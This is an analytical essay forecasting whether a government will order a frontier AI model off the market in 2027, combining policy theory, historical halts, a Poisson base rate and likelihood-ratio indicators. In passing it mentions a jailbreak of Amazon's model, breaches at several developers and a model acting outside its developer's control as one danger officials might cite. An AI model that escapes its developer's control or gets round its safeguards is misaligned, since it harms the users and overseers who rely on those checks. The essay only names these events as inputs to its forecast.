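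A model's influence on voters' opinions is far harder to prove than an offensive answer, which anyone can prove in seconds with a screenshot. Insulted politicians and child-protection officials have obvious reasons to demand a block. Voters may not know that their opinions have shifted, and a government that benefits from the shift is unlikely to complain. Content laws in many countries cover chatbots, but the First Amendment makes it very difficult for the US government to halt a model over what it says.

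Hacking looks like the most likely trigger for a worldwide withdrawal, because evidence emerges quickly, the complainants are powerful and the US government has already found a law to use. A biological trigger is less likely in any given month but would probably lead to a longer halt, since two weeks of work on a classifier would not settle the doubts.

### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon described policy as the meeting of three streams, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes as the recognition of a problem, the development of proposals and the political environment. These correspond fairly closely to a trigger, a legal instrument and a political motive, which is some support for forecasting the three together.

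Kingdon used the term *focusing event* for a shock that draws attention to a problem, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for an event that is sudden and fairly rare, harms a particular place or group or reveals possible harm to it, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The second 737 MAX crash and Fukushima qualify, but Amazon's jailbreak does not, because the public heard about it only after officials had acted. It alarmed a handful of people who could issue an order without public demand for one.

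The Hugging Face breach comes closer to the definition, and Congress responded to it more than the agencies did, though only with new bills. Among the examples DeLeo and colleagues give, the Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while school shootings regularly draw attention but seldom change the law. This research mostly concerns agendas and legislation, so it is a better guide to whether Congress will pass an emergency power than to whether Lutnick will send another letter.

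According to the research that DeLeo and colleagues review, single events tend not to lead to change, and experience has to build up first. This applies reasonably well to orders. The FAA acted after a second crash, the virus pause followed a run of accidents, and the June order came after weeks of friction over Mythos. Italy's block on ChatGPT after one leak is a clear exception. The same research suggests that governments learn from nearby jurisdictions, which would fit Malaysia's decision to block Grok a day after Indonesia did. Health threats usually become known gradually, as indicators accumulate, which is another reason to expect officials to respond slowly to biological warnings.

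However, a forecaster can't simply watch for focusing events. In the conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) accepts that nobody knows how much attention an event will command until its effects appear, which may take two years. The parts of the definition are more useful than the label "focusing event", because deaths, the number of people affected and the date when the public found out are all observable at the time.

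### Restraint without an order

Most technologies that people abandoned or delayed were never subject to a halt order. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases, and their causes vary widely (Maas 2022, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*). English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because failed arms-control agreements are remembered better than weapons that were never built.

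The table's lower half supports this, since in 2026 companies held back models, paused training and limited a release without being ordered to. The sawmills may also have a modern parallel, because a company that believes it needs a licence will ask permission whether or not the law requires it. *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026), published four days after the June letter, argued that the United States already had a licensing regime for frontier AI and didn't want to admit it.

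Maas doesn't expect restraint to come easily for AI. Earlier technologies were easier to give up when they needed years of work before any profit, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. Those conditions are weak or missing for AI. The short halts in the table fit that assessment, because Anthropic's customers were already using Fable 5 and wanted it back.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It suggests that regulators lean towards refusal because they get the blame when something they approved goes wrong and little credit when it goes well. Germany's ministers behaved that way in 2011, but the FAA didn't, and neither did the American officials who let several AI breaches pass. Refusing a new reactor takes away nothing that people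 already use, whereas officials who switch off a popular model quickly hear from its users. The paper's observation that attitudes to a technology are local fits these cases better, since DeepSeek's app returned in South Korea while Italy's ban stayed in place.

Neither collection can supply a base rate. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because it might harm others, so it leaves out cases in which people went ahead anyway.

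### How far to trust the counts

The table includes the aircraft and the reactors because their halts are famous, and nobody has listed the scares after which aviation and nuclear regulators did nothing. Its coverage of AI incidents that led to no order is better, but limited to those that companies or journalists disclosed. The British institute's reports to OpenAI suggest that many findings lead to a repair and never reach a minister.

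Four of the ten orders concern Grok, so the ten are also not all independent cases. Counting each company once leaves seven cases, and the tally on a quick return after concessions changes from six for and two against to four for and two against.

If governments have issued secret orders against unreleased models, the table omits them and so overrepresents halts of public products. This could partly explain why officials seem to act over what people might do with a model on sale but not over laboratory accidents.

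## An indicator forecast of the next forced halt

One worldwide withdrawal is enough evidence for only a rough forecast of the next forced halt. The forecast here is an illustration as of 5 December 2026. Most of its numbers are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

### What would count

Will a government order take a frontier model out of general use in its developer's home country between 6 December 2026 and 5 December 2027? The answer is yes if all of these conditions hold:

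- The model is the most capable one its developer offers to the general public, and the developer is in the top ten of a public ranking that the forecaster names in advance.
- A government body issues the order, or a court issues it at a government body's request, and the company would break the law by carrying on.
- Because of the order, most users in the home country lose access for at least 48 hours, starting within the 12 months. The order itself doesn't have to demand this.
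- The order becomes public by 5 January 2028.

Fable 5 would have counted as a forced halt because Americans lost access, even though the letter was about foreigners. Mythos 5 would not have counted because it was never on general sale. Italy's block on ChatGPT does not count because OpenAI is based in the United States. GPT-5.6 does not count because officials made a request and nobody lost a model they already had. A law that paused training would count only if it also took a model off the market.

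If Anthropic built reliable nationality checks and received the same letter again, Americans would keep their access and the question would resolve no under the home-country condition. A hospital in Toronto that depends on Fable could still lose access, so it should write a different question, which would have a higher probability.

### The base rate

By these rules there has been one order so far, the one in June, and no second order had become public by early December.

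A *Poisson model* treats such orders as events that arrive at random but at a steady average rate. If that rate is r orders a month, the chance of 12 months without one is e^(−12r), where e is about 2.718. Nobody knows r, so the forecaster averages over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the record better.

This requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the record began. The *Jeffreys prior* is a standard choice for someone who knows very little, and in a Poisson model it has the effect of adding half an event to the count. One order in T months becomes one and a half, and the averaging gives

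P(at least one order in the next 12 months) = 1 − (T / (T + 12))^1.5

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 45 months ago, so the fraction is 45/57, or 0.79. Raising it to the power 1.5 gives 0.70, which leaves a 30% chance of at least one order. This is close to the 33% that Laplace's rule gave for a worldwide withdrawal.

If we count instead from April 2026, when Anthropic previewed the first Mythos model, T is 8, the fraction is 8/20, and the chance is 75%.

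| Counting from | T | One order so far | If there had been two | One order, after six more quiet months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's release, March 2023 | 45 | 30% | 45% | 27% |
| Trump's return to office, January 2025 | 23 | 47% | 65% | 41% |
| Mythos preview, April 2026 | 8 | 75% | 90% | 60% |

Each further order adds 1 to the exponent, so the fourth column uses 2.5. Anyone who learns of a second order should switch to that column first.

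The starting date matters far more than the choice of prior. A prior that adds a whole event instead of half would raise the first figure from 30% to 38%, while moving the start to April would raise it to 75%. With only one event, the record is almost entirely the wait before it, so the estimate depends heavily on when the forecaster starts counting.

There is a reasonable case for starting the count in April. Anthropic thought the first Mythos model too dangerous for general release, and if earlier models were too weak to alarm a cabinet secretary, the absence of a halt in 2023 is weak evidence about 2027. But people find April interesting partly because of the order that followed in June, and starting a count shortly before a known event produces a high rate.

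One way to remove this bias is to start the record after the order. No further orders have followed in nearly six months, which gives 1 − (6/18)^0.5, or 42%. That figure is less biased than 75% but hardly more informative, because the record is so short and contains no events that most of the estimate comes from the prior.

The illustration starts from 30%, mainly to avoid double counting. The arguments for a later start are that models became more dangerous and that relations between companies and officials got worse, and indicators can represent both. A forecaster who started from 75% because of the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and then raised the odds because of the same quarrel, would count it twice.

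### Which law and which danger

Suppose an order does come. These are illustrative shares for the law behind it:

| Instrument | Share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | 55% | It worked within hours in June, and no court has rejected it |
| New statute | 7% | Congress would have to pass it and officials would have to use it, all within a year |
| EU powers | 3% | They cover only the EU market, and the leading developers are American or Chinese |
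| Data or content law | 15% | Officials use it often, but so far against foreign companies |
| Other | 20% | State lawsuits, emergency powers and laws that nobody has thought of |

The proportions among earlier orders are a poor guide to this forecast. Seven of the eight AI orders compared earlier used data or content law, but in all seven a government acted against a foreign company, so none would meet the home-country condition. Most of the remaining 15% is for China, whose rules allow officials to suspend a Chinese chatbot after its launch.

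Officials used a law already in force every time, and that pattern does carry over to the next halt. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, doubted that a legal mechanism exists for an industry-wide pause and thought restraints might come through existing laws such as product liability and "enhanced export controls".

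The export letter's probability is no higher than 55% because its effect in June depended on Anthropic being unable to tell Americans from foreigners. Companies have had six months to work on that problem. Officials also learned from the second letter how to exempt an approved organisation's foreign staff, so they could write a narrower order next time.

A new statute gets a small share because there is little time to pass one, not because interest is lacking. Sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act complained that the Commerce Department had used an export law "awkwardly" in June, The Next Web reported. A statute would also suit officials better than the export law.

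A plausible forecast of the danger that officials will put on record is 60% for hacking, 10% for biological weapons, 10% for a model acting outside its developer's control, 12% for illegal content or influence over opinion, and 8% for personal data and everything else. Hacking gets the largest share because it prompted the only order that meets the criteria and both White House requests that companies agreed to. Loss of control would get more than 10% if officials had reacted strongly to the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, but no known order followed any of them. Content prompted four of the eight AI orders but gets a much smaller share here, for the same reason that content law does.

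These two sets of shares are not independent. Most export letters would concern hacking, because the rules about foreign military intelligence fit it best. If four in five did, export letters about hacking would make up 44% of all halts (80% of 55%), compared with 33% if the shares were independent (60% of 55%).

### Ten indicators

The likelihood ratios below are judgements, and they compare years that bring an order with years that don't.

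| Indicator | Threshold | Effect on the odds | Latest public reading, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending emergency power | A chamber of Congress passes a bill that lets an official halt a model | Up, × 1.2 | Not met; new outline on 19 November |
| Public quarrel | A leading developer and its government are in court against each other | Up, × 1.5 | Met; Anthropic and the Pentagon |
| Partner's warning | An investor, large customer or testing body tells officials that a model on sale is unsafe | Up, × 3 | None publicly known since June |
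| Refusal of a request | The company or an official confirms that it refused to restrict a model | Up, × 5 | None publicly known since June |
| Attack with victims | Officials say a model helped cause at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Up, × 4 | None publicly known |
| Approaching election | The home country holds a national election within six months | Up, × 1.2 | Not met in the US; the midterms are over |
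| Withheld model goes on sale | A developer releases a model that it had held back as too dangerous | Up, × 1.5 | Gemini 4 Argon, withheld in September, is the one to watch |
| Foreign block | Another large country blocks the same developer's model | Up, × 1.3 | None publicly known since January |
| Court defeat | A federal court rules that export law doesn't cover remote use of a model | Down, × 0.6 | No ruling |
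| Review before release | The leading developers show officials new models before launch | Down, × 0.5 | Met, on evidence from August |

**Pending power.** Three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" when the danger is serious and immediate. The sponsors had no bill text yet and were still asking experts for advice. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also drafting a power to block unsafe models.

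Newsweek reported that two Democrats and a Republican are forming a House caucus on AI safety. But Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any new law has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had found little consensus in Congress in September. The outgoing Republican Thomas Massie wrote that he didn't think Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it".

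The ratio is only 1.2 because officials managed without a statute in June. A pending bill might even make them wait for clearer powers.

The **quarrel** indicator is plainly on, although the latest evidence is a few months old. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted summary judgment against the Pentagon, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the evidence that the government had submitted to justify its actions as "slim". Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Undersecretary Emil Michael then announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Anthropic has also asked the appeals court in Washington to reconsider its own ruling, so the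 dispute continues.

This bitter dispute gets a ratio of only 1.5 because it went on all summer and autumn without a second order, even as Anthropic disclosed its own test breaches. The dispute is also why a court defeat over export law gets 0.6 rather than a ratio near zero. The Pentagon lost in one court but kept the label under another statute, and the Commerce Department could likewise look for a different power.

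**Victims.** The threshold comes from the AI Kill Switch Act. Tom's Hardware reports that the act would also require companies to tell the Department of Homeland Security about such incidents within 15 days, which would make this indicator much easier to read. A forecaster who prefers the FRONTIER Act's higher threshold should use a larger ratio, perhaps 8, and expect that threshold to be met less often. The 2026 breaches had victims in that outsiders' systems were broken into, but on the public evidence they came nowhere near either threshold.

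**Elections and opinion.** Elections are included as an indicator because the one in Baden-Württemberg probably hastened Germany's reactor shutdown in 2011. Senator Bernie Sanders said AI had become "a major campaign issue" in the midterms. Those are over, and the next US national election, in November 2028, is outside the forecast period.

The list leaves out opinion polls. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Support that high would probably be about the same in years with a halt order and years without one, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

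### Updating the odds

Two of the ten indicators are clearly met, the quarrel and the review before release. They seem reasonably separate, since Anthropic attended the White House meeting about the review framework in August while it was suing the Pentagon. Starting from 30%:

30 : 70 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 22.5 : 70

That is 22.5/92.5, or about 24%.

The sum leaves out indicators that are not met. Their absence should in principle lower the odds, but Amazon's warning and Anthropic's refusal both came within about a day of the June order, so we can infer very little from the lack of a warning in December about whether there will be one the following autumn.

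The three-step method from the beginning, with trigger, motive and power, provides a check. It now needs a fourth step for companies that give way to a request:

- An alarming finding about a model on public sale reaches officials within the year: 90%.
- Given that finding, officials want the model withdrawn: 50%.
- The company refuses: 40%. This is Laplace's rule applied to the three known requests, of which Anthropic resisted one.
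- Officials find a usable power: 80%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps gives about 14%, well below the base rate of 24%. The refusal step causes the gap, because the product would be 36% if companies always refused. The base rate can't account for companies that may have become more willing to compromise after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The four steps don't cover orders that come without a request first. They were also written with Washington in mind, so they probably miss orders from China and the American states.

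A figure of 20% lies between the two. It also agrees with FutureSearch's June forecasts for another American developer, which imply about a 20% chance of an order during 2027 if there is none before then. Applying the shares above to 20% gives roughly an 11% chance of a halt by export-control letter and a 12% chance of one over hacking. These outcomes overlap heavily, so their probabilities can't simply be added.

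### When indicators are linked

Suppose that in March 2027 a large customer warns the Treasury about a new model, and its developer then refuses to withdraw it. The table gives ratios of 3 and 5, and it is tempting to multiply by both:

20 : 80 × 3 × 5 = 300 : 80

This gives 79%. But officials seldom ask a company to withdraw a model unless somebody has alarmed them, so most refusals follow a warning. Imagine 100 years like 2027, of which 20 bring an order:

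| | 20 years with an order | 80 years without |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 12 | 16 |
| Refusal | 10 | 8 |
| Both | 9 | 7 |

The separate ratios are right. Warnings occur in 60% of the years with an order and 20% of the others, and refusals occur in 50% and 10%. But of the 16 years with both, 9 have an order, which is 56%. Of the 18 years with a refusal, with or without a warning, 10 have an order, which is also 56%. Once the forecaster knows about the refusal, the warning adds almost nothing, and treating the two as independent overstates the chance of an order by 23 percentage points.

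The same mistake is easy to make with facts that are already public. In June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, as Fortune reported. The move was a direct result of the quarrel, so it adds little new information, even though a government loses less by halting a model it no longer uses. Counting it as a separate indicator with a ratio of 1.5 would still raise the 24% to 33%.

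A crude remedy is to group facts that belong to one chain of events and use only the largest ratio from each group. A warning, the request it prompts, the refusal and the angry posts afterwards would together get a ratio of 5. This will sometimes understate the evidence, but overstating it seems the greater risk when the ratios are this uncertain.

### Can one event support a forecast?

This forecast rests on a single event, and the wide range for the base rate, 30% to 75%, largely reflects that. The 20% is an estimate that more careful work with the indicators could not turn into a measurement. Nothing in the record would prove an estimate of 10% or 35% wrong.

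The record contains more than one event, though. It includes years in which no American official halted a model, three requests with different outcomes, and breaches at four developers that led to no known order. These observations are why the ratio is higher for a refusal than for a quarrel. They are thin evidence, but ignoring them would make the forecast worse.

People also have to act on some probability, even if they never write it down. For a firm that would lose $500,000 if its main model disappeared for 18 days, a backup supplier that costs $50,000 a year is worth paying for when the chance of a halt is above 10%. Every estimate here, from 14% to 75%, is above that, so the firm can decide without knowing which is best. If the backup costs $100,000, the break-even point is 20%, which falls within the range of estimates, so the forecast doesn't settle the decision.

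Writing the number down in advance also makes it possible to score the forecast. A few days after the June order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum argued in Fortune that anyone betting on AI companies should have seen government intervention coming. He may be right, but a remark made after the event can't be scored. A forecast of 20% will get a Brier score of 0.04 if no halt occurs and 0.64 if one does, and enough such forecasts would eventually show whose judgement to trust.

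### Would published indicators change behaviour?

A harder problem is that companies and officials can read the same list and change their behavior. If everyone knows that a refusal multiplies the odds of a halt by 5, a company's lawyers will advise it never to refuse. It will instead ask for more time, offer a partial restriction or dispute the meaning of the request. Officials might make requests by phone so that there is no written record to confirm later. An investor in Amazon's position might keep a finding to itself if a warning could take a model it has invested in off the market.

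Public refusals would then become rarer, and only serious ones would remain, so the ratio for a refusal should rise. The absence of a public refusal would be less reassuring than it is now.

A published list would probably add little to what everyone has already learned from the June order, because companies watch what happens to their competitors far more closely than they read forecasts. Some of the adaptation even came before the order. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic switched off its models.

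Some indicators are also much harder to manipulate than others. A company can't easily hide ten deaths, a court ruling or a vote in the House. The ratios for those indicators should stay accurate, but the ratios for indicators that depend on private conversations need checking after every new request, even one that ends quietly.

If a company reads the forecast, fixes its safeguards and avoids an order, the forecast will look too high even though it did some good. A high forecast could also make a halt more likely, if officials took it as a sign that another halt would be normal. A Brier score would not capture either effect. A forecaster can partly allow for them by recording each outcome together with whether officials made a request and what the company changed in response.
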